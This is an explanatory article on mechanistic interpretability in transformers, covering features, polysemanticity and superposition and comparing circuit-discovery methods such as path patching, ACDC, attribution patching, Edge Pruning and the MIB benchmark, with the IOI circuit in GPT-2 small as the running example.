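# Finding circuits in transformers and confirming which feature each component acts on

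## Circuits, features and components that serve several features

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. Mechanistic interpretability is the effort to work out, from the numbers inside a trained network, what procedure the network follows. Much of this effort goes into finding circuits, which are small portions of the network's computation that are each enough to produce one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right person's name. Finding a circuit identifies its parts and connections, but not what each part does. When a part does several jobs in the model as a whole, researchers need further experiments to learn which of them it is doing in this circuit.

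Research of this kind began with images. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, examined InceptionV1, an image classifier, neuron by neuron. They proposed that such networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect the features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Their main example was the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curved edges at one orientation. They gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Among other things, they drew artificial curves and checked the response, rotated images and saw one detector's response weaken as that of the detector for the next orientation strengthened, looked at which later neurons used the output, and built a replacement by setting every weight by hand. Little later work on language models gives nearly as much evidence for every part of a circuit.

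The same network had a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues could find no subtle property common to all three. They noted that such neurons make circuits hard to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

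*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to language models, starting with toy transformers of at most two layers. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation of why neurons like the cat-and-car one exist.

### The transformer as a graph

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score (a logit) for every token that might come next. For each token in the text, it keeps a vector called the residual stream. The vector starts as a code for the token, and each layer adds to it. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into logits.

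Each transformer layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. A head computes how much weight to give each earlier position, then copies over a transformed version of the information there. Separate matrices determine the weights and what is copied, so researchers can study the two separately. The MLP processes the vector at each position independently, passing it through a set of neurons, which are simple units with a nonlinear response.

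Apart from a rescaling step, every block reads from the residual stream through one linear map and adds its result back through another. The usual textbook presentation obscures this slightly by stacking the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by that head's own matrix and summing. The heads in a layer therefore act independently of one another, and the stream is only a running total that does no processing of its own.

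The model can therefore be treated as a graph. A later block's input is the sum of everything earlier blocks have added, so each block connects to every later one, even across many layers. GPT-2 small, the language model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP each. That makes 156 blocks and over 11,000 connections between them, without dividing blocks into neurons or splitting a head's input into its separate parts.

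A component, or node, is whatever unit the analysis treats as one piece: a head, an MLP, a single neuron, or one of the learned features described later. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to a later component. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. It tests whether a subgraph meets this definition by switching off every node outside it and checking whether the model still shows the behaviour.

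They also point out that their definition is coarser than the one in *Zoom In*, where Olah and colleagues used features as the nodes of a circuit. Anyone who had found a circuit in that sense already knew what its nodes stood for. Using attention heads as nodes makes the search far more practical, because the heads are already defined by the architecture, but the finished circuit may include parts whose meaning is unknown.

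### Features, polysemanticity and superposition

A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the model represents. "This is Python code" and "this name has appeared before" are both candidates. This definition is loose, and Elhage and colleagues considered three versions of it in their work on toy models. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which is too broad because it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes useful properties that a model has found and people have not. They leaned towards the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, though they conceded that this is slightly circular. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, define a feature as an interpretable property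 that most humans would recognise. Experimenters can hardly avoid a definition like this, because a person usually has to write or select the inputs that contain the feature.

Most researchers model a feature as a direction in activation space, the space of vectors that a layer or component produces. If features 1, 2 and 3 are present in amounts f₁, f₂ and f₃, and their directions are w₁, w₂ and w₃, the activation is h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃. This remains a hypothesis about trained networks. Its best-known support comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

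A component is polysemantic if it responds to or acts on more than one feature. The cat-and-car neuron is the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes an attention head, L12H0, with two clearly distinct behaviours. In some contexts it raises the score of the next item in an ordered sequence. In others it raises the score of an acronym. For instance, it attends to the word "Defense" when the correct next token is "OSD".

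In superposition, a model represents more features than its activation space has dimensions. For example, three arrows of length one can represent features A, B and C on a two-dimensional page. The arrows start at the centre and point straight up, down to the left and down to the right. Projecting the activation onto a feature's arrow gives the reading for that feature. Because the arrows are 120 degrees apart, each one's projection onto another is minus one half.

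If only A is present, with strength 1, the readings are 1 for A and −½ for each of B and C. A unit that turns negative numbers into zero removes the two false readings and leaves the correct one, so three features fit into two dimensions without loss when they occur one at a time. If A and B occur together at strength 1, each reads only ½. If all three occur together at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, as if no feature were present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to show that whether features can be read correctly depends on which ones occur together. Any linear reading of a feature consists of the feature's own signal plus cross-talk from every other feature whose direction overlaps with the reading direction.

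The arrangement works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Two independent features that each occur once in a hundred inputs occur together once in ten thousand. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them, and varied how often the features occurred. When features were common, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. These networks were built for the experiment and trained on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much would carry over to real models. High-dimensional spaces at least have room for many features, since the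 number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Polysemanticity is a property of a single unit and superposition is a property of the whole space and the directions in it, though people often treat the two as the same. Shi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two neurons and two features, where each feature lies along one neuron's axis. If both feature directions are turned by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. The two directions are still at right angles, however, so the features don't interfere with each other, and turning the axes to match restores one feature per neuron. Under superposition, no choice of axes can give every feature its own axis, because there are more features than axes. Superposition among a layer's neurons therefore makes some of them polysemantic, but a polysemantic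 neuron does not prove superposition. Researchers still dispute how common polysemantic neurons are in language models.

The distinction between polysemanticity and superposition is even greater for attention heads. A neuron outputs one number, but a head outputs a vector, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and can write dozens of features in orthogonal directions. A head with several functions is therefore polysemantic in the sense that matters for circuits, even if no features in its output are in superposition.

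The residual stream has no neurons, and one could rotate it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. So it makes little sense to ask whether one of its coordinates is polysemantic, though the stream may well hold features in superposition.

### The experiments, in brief

Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input, and measures how much the output changes. A large change means the behaviour depended on something in the original activation that the replacement lacked.

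Activation patching runs the model on two inputs and copies a component's activation from one run into the other. If a patch from "The capital city of Italy is" moves the answer to "The capital city of France is" away from Paris and towards Rome, the component carries information that differs between the two prompts (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*).

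Steering means adding a feature's direction to an activation, or scaling the amount already there, and observing the output. It tests whether the rest of the model responds to that direction as one would expect from the feature's label.

Probe prompts are inputs that contain one candidate feature without the other. For example, to distinguish "is a politician" from "is political", the set needs political text that names no politician. To distinguish "is a politician" from "is a person", it needs text about people who are not politicians. Gurnee and colleagues raise this difficulty in choosing examples.

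A probing classifier is a small model that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a transformer's activations. When it succeeds, the activations contain information about the property. Rai and colleagues stress that this is a correlation and does not show that the transformer uses the information.

These methods all need a component or direction to work on, and two further tools supply finer ones. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total size of the numbers in the list, so the autoencoder has to describe each activation with a few active units. Researchers hope that each unit then represents one feature. A transcoder also uses a sparse list, but it predicts a block's output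 from the block's input, so it approximates the block's computation instead of only redescribing the result. The units of both tools are learned features, which are estimates of the network's own features. Shi and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder can score well on the usual measures while splitting one of the network's features across several units.

### Which components matter, and what each one acts on

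All of this work concerns which components a behaviour depends on and which feature each of those components acts on while producing it. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the basic experiment for heads, which is to remove one, measure the change in performance, and infer whether the task depends on it. This can show at most that a head is necessary, not which feature it acts on, because a head that supplies a name and a head that supplies a position can be equally necessary.

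There is decent evidence that many attention heads have more than one job, so a label worked out for a head in one circuit may not apply in another. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined by hand the ten learned features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. This figure is rough, because it rests on only ten features per head and a human judgement of what counts as unrelated, and it concerns one small model. But even if it were much too high, labels would not be safe to reuse.

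Induction heads are known for continuing repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier, they predict "B" after the next "A". In the circuit that Wang and colleagues studied, heads of this type instead help give later heads the position of a repeated name. A researcher who relied on the label from earlier work would have described their role wrongly.

The circuit that GPT-2 small uses to identify the indirect object of a sentence shows that finding a component doesn't establish which feature it acts on. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Four heads in the circuit attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John", and their output keeps later heads from copying "John" as the answer. The four heads could be passing on the repeated name, so that later heads avoid "John" wherever it occurs, or the position of the first "John",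 so that later heads avoid that position whatever name is there. Both would have the same effect on this sentence, so we can't tell from it which one the heads pass on.

Ablation cannot show whether a component acts on the repeated name or on its position. Wang and colleagues took their replacement values from sentences with three different names, which contain neither a repeated name nor the position of one. Both accounts therefore predict that the model will do worse, and the size of the drop does not show which is correct.

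Swapping the first two names gives an input that separates the accounts: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The repeated name is still "John", but its first occurrence has moved. Patching the heads' output from this sentence into a run on the original should change nothing if the heads pass on only the name. If they pass on only the position, later heads will avoid the place where "Mary" stands in the original and copy "John" instead. The converse test puts random names in the same places, which keeps the position information but removes the name information. Wang and colleagues tried six such combinations and measured the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one, so a negative number means the model gives the repeated name the higher logit.

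| Name information in the patch | Position kept | Position inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The two names exchanged | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position information makes the model rank the wrong name above the right one, even though the name information is intact. Destroying the name information reduces the margin by about a third and leaves the answer right. Wang and colleagues found that all six results fit well with a simple sum in which position contributes 2.31 in one direction or the other and the name contributes 0.99. The heads pass on both kinds of information, and position has more than twice the effect.

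"Position" also needed a further test, because it could mean the place in the text or the distance between the two occurrences. Wang and colleagues patched in activations from sentences with longer openings but the same distance. The margin barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57, which suggests that "position" here means distance.

A result of this kind supports a stronger claim than a successful probing classifier does. Shi and colleagues distinguish six strengths of claim about a feature. A weak claim is that some decoder can extract the feature from the activations. A stronger one is that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the pathway specified in the explanation. The strongest is that the explanation correctly predicts the results of interventions that were not used to construct it. A claim about which feature a component acts on belongs in the upper half of this scale, so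 decoding alone cannot establish it.

In the experiment on names and positions, Wang and colleagues patched all four heads together, so the figures are for the group as a whole. The table could look the same whether all four heads carry both the name and the position, or one carries only the name and another only the position.

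## How a circuit is found

A search for a circuit starts with a behaviour, a set of prompts that produce it, and a number that measures how strongly the model shows it. Researchers then change parts of the model and see how the number changes. They first did this by hand, which is how they found the best-known circuit, the one that GPT-2 small uses to choose between "Mary" and "John".

### The manual search

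The task in that search is indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Their main metric was the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the correct name over the repeated one, and it ranked the correct name higher 99.3% of the time. The correct name's average probability was only 49%, since other words can also follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference compares only the two names, so those other words don't affect it.

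They worked backwards from the output with a technique they named path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component that reads it, whereas path patching limits the change to chosen routes. To test the route from a head to the logits, they ran the model on an IOI prompt and on a corrupted version with three unrelated names in place of the original names. They then reran the IOI prompt with the head's output taken from the corrupted run, while every other attention head kept its original output. The change could reach the logits through the residual stream and the MLPs, but not through other attention heads. If the logit difference fell, the head contributed directly to the right answer.

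Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer, counting from zero) lowered the logit difference, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. Wang and colleagues then ran separate experiments to find out what these heads do. The first three heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. To test whether they copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers took the residual stream at a name's position, multiplied it by the matrix that determines what the head copies, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three the Name Mover Heads. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names but lower the logit of the name they attend to, so the researchers called them Negative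 Name Mover Heads. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge against confident mistakes.

Wang and colleagues next investigated why the Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" and not to "John". A head's query is the part of its input that helps determine where it attends, so they repeated the path patching with the Name Movers' queries as the destination. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, the same four as in the experiment on names and positions, had the largest effects. Patching them made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John", so the researchers called them S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for the subject of the sentence).

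The S-Inhibition Heads in turn depend on heads that are active at the second "John". Some of these, the Duplicate Token Heads, attend to the first "John". Others attend to the word just after it, as induction heads do, and rely on Previous Token Heads, which copy information about each word to the position after it.

Wang and colleagues then removed all three Name Mover Heads at once to check whether they had missed anything. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. The researchers identified these heads with a new round of path patching and added the eight strongest to the circuit as Backup Name Mover Heads. Four of these closely resemble the Name Movers, but one seems to track the subjects of clauses. A component's measured importance therefore depends on which other components are working, which matters for every method below.

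The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups: three Name Movers, two Negative Name Movers, eight Backup Name Movers, four S-Inhibition Heads, and nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads. It covers only attention heads. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task, and Wang and colleagues did not work out what the MLPs contribute. They also had better evidence for some heads' labels than for others. They checked the Duplicate Token Heads' attention on random sequences of tokens, but did not have time to check whether the heads' weights match their supposed function.

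Researchers used path patching to find the heads, and named them based on attention patterns and experiments designed for each group. Later methods automate finding the components but not naming them.

### Removing edges one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the common workflow as three steps: choosing a behaviour, prompts and a metric; deciding what counts as a component; and patching repeatedly until only the necessary parts remain. The paper's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), carries out the last step.

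ACDC starts with the whole graph and visits the components in order from the output back to the input. At each component, it tries cutting the incoming edges one at a time. To cut an edge, it feeds the later component the value that the earlier one had on a corrupted prompt. It then compares the reduced model's output with the full model's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. If the cut raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently. Otherwise it puts the edge back. For example, if τ is 0.01 and the divergence so far is 0.050, ACDC removes an edge if cutting it raises the divergence to 0.053, but keeps it if the divergence rises to 0.080.

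Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on the Greater-Than task, in which the model should complete sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" so that the second year is later than the first. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five types of component in the manual circuit.

The algorithm is less reliable than this result suggests. Changing the metric or the corrupted prompts can substantially change the circuit it finds, and in one experiment changing the order in which ACDC tested the edges did too. It also tends to miss components that work against the right answer. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference as the metric for IOI, ACDC did not recover the Negative Name Mover Heads, because removing them improves the score. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds.

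The main practical problem is computing time. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately, and ACDC needs at least one new forward pass over the prompts for each edge it tests. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) found that ACDC took just over five hours on IOI with 200 prompts and more than eleven hours with 400, using a single high-end graphics processor. CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, has about 3.87 million edges, and each pass through it also takes longer.

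Syed, Rager and Conmy write in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) that the number of passes ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of components. This seems to be a slip, because ACDC tests each edge once, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Even quadratic growth makes ACDC impractical for large models.

### Estimating every edge at once

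Attribution patching replaces the separate experiments with an estimate. Let a be an activation on the clean prompt, a′ the same activation on the corrupted prompt, and M the metric. Patching measures M(a′) − M(a). The gradient of M with respect to a gives the rate at which the metric changes when each number in a changes slightly, so if M were a straight line between the two activations, the effect would be exactly

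score = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a,

with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. For an edge, a is the output of the earlier component, and the gradient is the one at the input of the later component.

The formula saves time because it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are. The forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives a′, the forward pass on the clean prompt gives a, and the backward pass gives the gradients for the whole model. Syed and colleagues applied the formula to every edge and kept the edges with the largest absolute scores, a method known as edge attribution patching (EAP).

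When Syed and colleagues compared the results with circuits that people had found by hand, EAP did better overall than ACDC. However, EAP's scores were poor estimates of the effects of patching. On the task of completing a Python function's documentation, the scores explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large as they should be, judging by the fitted line. EAP can evidently find many of the right edges without measuring their importance well. The researchers point out that the manual circuits used as the standard are also imperfect. They recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges it keeps, which worked better than EAP alone.

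An example with one activation shows how the estimate can fail. Suppose the metric is M = min(a, 1), where a is the activation. If a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, patching in the corrupted value lowers M from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But M is flat at a = 3, so the gradient there is 0 and attribution patching estimates the effect as (0 − 3) × 0 = 0. It gives the component the same score as an irrelevant one, even though the metric depends entirely on it.

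Integrated gradients, a technique from earlier work on which inputs affect a network's output, corrects this by averaging the gradient along the line between the two values. The gradient is 1 between 0 and 1, and 0 between 1 and 3, so its average is ⅓. The estimated effect is therefore (0 − 3) × ⅓ = −1, which is the true effect.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined this idea with EAP and called the result EAP-IG. They don't move each activation along its own line. They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts (the vectors with which the model starts), run the model on each blend, and average the gradients:

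score = (a′ − a) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂v, with the gradient for step k taken at the input z′ + (k/m)(z − z′).

Here z and z′ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, v is the input to the later component, L is the metric with its sign reversed, and m is the number of steps. The paper uses m = 5, so the method needs five forward and backward passes for the gradients, plus the passes that store the activations. This takes about five times as much compute as EAP, but the amount still doesn't grow with the number of edges.

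Five steps are too few for an exact answer in the example. If a moves evenly from 0 to 3, the five points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. Only the first lies on the slope, so the estimate is −0.6, while 100 steps would give −0.99. For choosing edges, −0.6 is still far better than 0. A real model adds another source of error because blending the inputs changes every activation at once, whereas patching changes one. This is consistent with the results of Hanna and colleagues, in which EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the true effects on all six tasks, always higher than EAP's, but its total error was not consistently smaller.

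Averaging also makes KL divergence usable as a metric. Plain EAP would give every edge a score of zero, because the divergence between the model and itself on the clean prompt is at its minimum, zero, where the gradient is also zero.

Hanna and colleagues judged the circuits by faithfulness, here meaning how much of the model's performance remains when corrupted values replace everything outside the circuit. On GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits equalled or beat EAP's on all six tasks. The gap was widest on subject–verb agreement (completing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is"), where EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had scored the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP too low, and without that edge the rest of the circuit receives little useful input. On IOI, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the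 logit difference, while circuits built from real patching passed 0.8.

### Changing the backward pass

Relevance patching (RelP) uses the same two forward passes and one backward pass as attribution patching, but changes how the backward pass treats the nonlinear parts of the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as taking the gradient through a replacement model, which computes the same outputs as the original but passes gradients back by different rules.

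*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes these rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides a network's output into shares for its inputs while keeping their total constant. Most of the rules treat part of a computation as constant. For example, a neuron in GPT-2 multiplies its input x by a factor that depends on x, and the rule treats that factor as a fixed number. Other rules hold the attention weights and the scale factor in the normalisation step constant.

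The same treatment works on the example above. At a = 3, the output min(a, 1) = 1 can be written as a × ⅓. Holding the ⅓ fixed gives the correct effect, (0 − 3) × ⅓ = −1, from a single backward pass. But this is correct only because the corrupted value is 0. If the corrupted value were 2, the metric would still be 1, so the true effect would be 0. The ordinary gradient would correctly give 0, while the modified one would give (2 − 3) × ⅓ = −⅓. RelP therefore removes some errors and introduces others, and only experiments can show which are worse in practice.

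Rezaei Jafari and colleagues computed the true patching effects on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models and measured how well each method's scores matched them. RelP improved on attribution patching, most of all for MLPs and the residual stream. For the MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. These comparisons all used a single task. On a second task, subject–verb agreement in a small model, RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients and took less computation to find.

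A search that holds attention weights constant ignores any effect a component has by changing where later heads attend. In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads affect the output mainly by changing where the Name Movers attend, so the search would overlook this route.

### Learning which parts to keep

The methods so far all score each edge separately, even when they compute the scores together. The backup heads make this a concern, because removing two components can do far more damage than their separate effects would suggest. Mask learning instead chooses all the edges jointly.

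In Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, every edge has a number z between 0 and 1, called its mask. The later component receives z times the clean activation plus (1 − z) times the corrupted one. Gradient descent adjusts the masks but not the model's weights. The objective combines the KL divergence from the full model's output with a penalty that pushes the masks towards a target number of removed edges. After training, a cut-off sets each mask to 0 or 1, and the edges with a 1 form the circuit. Each training step takes a forward and a backward pass, and computing the corrupted activations takes another forward pass.

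The times and divergences below are from Bhaskar and colleagues, for IOI in GPT-2 small. The three methods they timed each kept about 3.4% of the edges. A lower divergence means the circuit's output is closer to the model's.

| Method | Passes through the model | Seconds, 200 prompts | Seconds, 100,000 prompts | Divergence, 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | At least one forward pass per edge | 18,783 | Not run | 0.92 |
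| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 21 | 12,260 | 3.47 |
| EAP-IG | 5 forward and backward, plus those that store activations | – | – | – |
| RelP | 2 forward, 1 backward | – | – | – |
| Edge Pruning | 1 forward and 1 backward per training step, plus corrupted runs | 2,756 | 3,042 | 0.25 |

Edge Pruning's running time hardly grows with the number of prompts because Bhaskar and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed. For a small set of prompts, EAP is over a hundred times faster, but it finds a much worse circuit.

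Bhaskar and colleagues also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, on logical expressions such as "not False and True", using 32 GPUs. With instructions in the prompt, a circuit of 1,041 of the model's 3.87 million edges was 79.25% accurate, compared with 82% for the whole model. With worked examples instead, a circuit of 1,464 edges was 87.25% accurate, compared with 89.25% for the whole model. The two circuits shared 653 edges. The researchers examined only a small region of these circuits and say that a full interpretation remains difficult.

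*IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu et al., 2025) learns masks without corrupted prompts. It replaces part of each activation with random noise that has the same average and spread as the activation, so a component's output becomes λ times its true value plus (1 − λ) times the noise. Training adjusts all the λs together to keep the model's output close to the original while letting through as little information as possible. The components with the highest λs make up the circuit. This saves designing a corrupted prompt for every task, but the noise removes everything in the activation that varies from one prompt to the next, not only the information that differs between the original and corrupted prompts.

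In GPT-2 small, IBCircuit found better edge-level circuits than ACDC and EAP on both IOI and Greater-Than. When the units were attention heads, it did well on IOI with few heads but did worse than ACDC on Greater-Than when the circuit had to be small. Bian and colleagues suggest this is because Greater-Than has many correct answers instead of one.

### How the methods compare

Research groups have used different tasks, prompts and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) standardises all three. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark and reports on a competition based on it. The benchmark's circuit track uses four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1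 with 8 billion parameters.

For each task and model, a method has to supply circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the edges. The benchmark computes the faithfulness of each as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every edge corrupted. A value of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the model, and 0 means that it does no better than the fully corrupted one. MIB then draws the curve of faithfulness against circuit size and derives two scores from it. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better.

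CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out components opposing the right answer, such as the Negative Name Mover Heads, can do the task better than the whole model. A method can therefore raise its CPR by discarding components the model uses, so CMD is the better metric when the goal is to explain the model.

Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. One team averaged the scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and an Edge Pruning run that started from EAP-IG's scores. Another focused on selecting edges after EAP-IG had scored them. It resampled the prompts, dropped edges whose scores changed sign between samples, controlled the share of edges with positive scores, and chose the final set by integer programming, which finds the best combination under constraints. The third scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. In the table, each cell lists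 CMD, then CPR. The Qwen model has half a billion parameters.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 / – | 0.72 / – | 0.73 / – |
| Patching every edge | – / 2.30 | – / 1.21 | – / 0.85 |
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
| EAP-IG (blended inputs) | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
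| Sign filter and integer programming | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |

On IOI in GPT-2 small, the CMD scores (lower is better) are now too close together to separate the methods. The scores differ more on other tasks and models, and no method is best on all of them. Filtering edges by sign gave the best or nearly the best CMD in most of its entries, but on multiple choice in Llama-3.1 it scored 0.45, while plain EAP scored 0.09. On the difficult science questions, EAP scored 0.18, better than the two versions of EAP-IG, which scored 0.22 and 0.37. The method based on whole paths scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen.

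The replacement value mattered more than many of these refinements. When EAP computed its scores from average activations instead of corrupted prompts, its CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small rose from 0.03 to 0.29. The benchmark tests circuits with corrupted prompts, so it favours methods that also search with them. A good score therefore shows that a circuit matches the model's behaviour under one kind of intervention.

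### Newer approaches

Work from 2026 relaxes some of the conditions that these methods share, such as the need for many prompts of the same type. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) look for the circuit behind the answer to a single prompt. EAP-IG does poorly at this. With 1,000 edges of GPT-2 small, its circuits for single IOI prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while one circuit for the whole set of prompts recovered about 65%. Wu and Barez attribute the poor results to noisy gradients, which average out over many prompts but not over one, and to edges whose separate effects don't add up to their combined effect.

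A search on a paraphrase of the prompt sometimes succeeds where a search on the original fails. One method therefore scores several paraphrases, builds a circuit from each, and keeps the one that best reproduces the answer to the original prompt. On questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, circuits found this way with 1.3% of a model's edges recovered about 60% of its performance on average. In one MMLU subject, EAP-IG alone needed about a quarter of the edges just to beat a random selection.

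*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses paraphrases instead of corrupted prompts. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, takes the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights and averages it over paraphrases of each example. It then stacks the averages for all the examples and applies singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of what the gradients have in common. It does this separately for the attention weights and the MLP weights in each layer. A head scores highly if the gradients in its layer agree across examples and the head accounts for a large share of the main directions.

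On twelve tasks in two small models, the rankings were about as good as or better than those of EAP and its variants, and in GPT-2 small the top-ten lists of heads for IOI contained only heads from the published circuit. Unlike patching scores, these scores identify weights whose adjustment would consistently change the loss, and computing them changes no activations. Zhang and colleagues therefore still had to corrupt the top-ranked parts afterwards to see whether the task depended on them.

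Every method so far also starts its search from scratch on each new task. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network to do the search. EAP-IG first reduces GPT-2 small to its 3,000 highest-scoring edges for the task. At each step, the network chooses to remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, to remove all the remaining outgoing edges of one component, or to stop. It gains reward for making the circuit smaller and loses reward if faithfulness drops below a target. Khadka trained the network on twelve tasks (four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and Python documentation) and tested it on seven others.

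Without further training, the network found circuits of 480 to 1,175 edges for the new tasks. Brief training on each task made the circuits smaller. The circuit for a simple syllogism shrank from 1,175 edges to 290, while its faithfulness rose from 0.83 to 0.92. Khadka acknowledges that a separate search for each task still finds smaller circuits with less computation. For now, then, the result mainly shows that some of the network's learned search ability carries over between tasks.

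### What a high score means

A high patching score means that replacing the component's activation changes the metric on the prompt pairs tested. Gradient methods estimate this change. The score depends as much on the choice of pairs as on the component, because the replacement changes only the information that differs between the two prompts.

Exchanging the two names throughout the sentence about Mary and John gives "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The repeated name is now "Mary", but its first occurrence is still the second name in the sentence. A head that passed on only the position of the repeated name would give the same output on both prompts and score zero, even though the model relies on it. Hanna and colleagues instead corrupted their IOI prompts by changing the second "John" to a third name. With that pair, both this head and a head that passed on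 only the name would score highly.

The formula for attribution patching shows why the score cannot tell these heads apart. Suppose that a head's output differs between the two prompts in two features, by amounts Δ₁ and Δ₂ along the directions w₁ and w₂. If g is the gradient, then

score = (Δ₁w₁ + Δ₂w₂) · g = Δ₁(w₁ · g) + Δ₂(w₂ · g).

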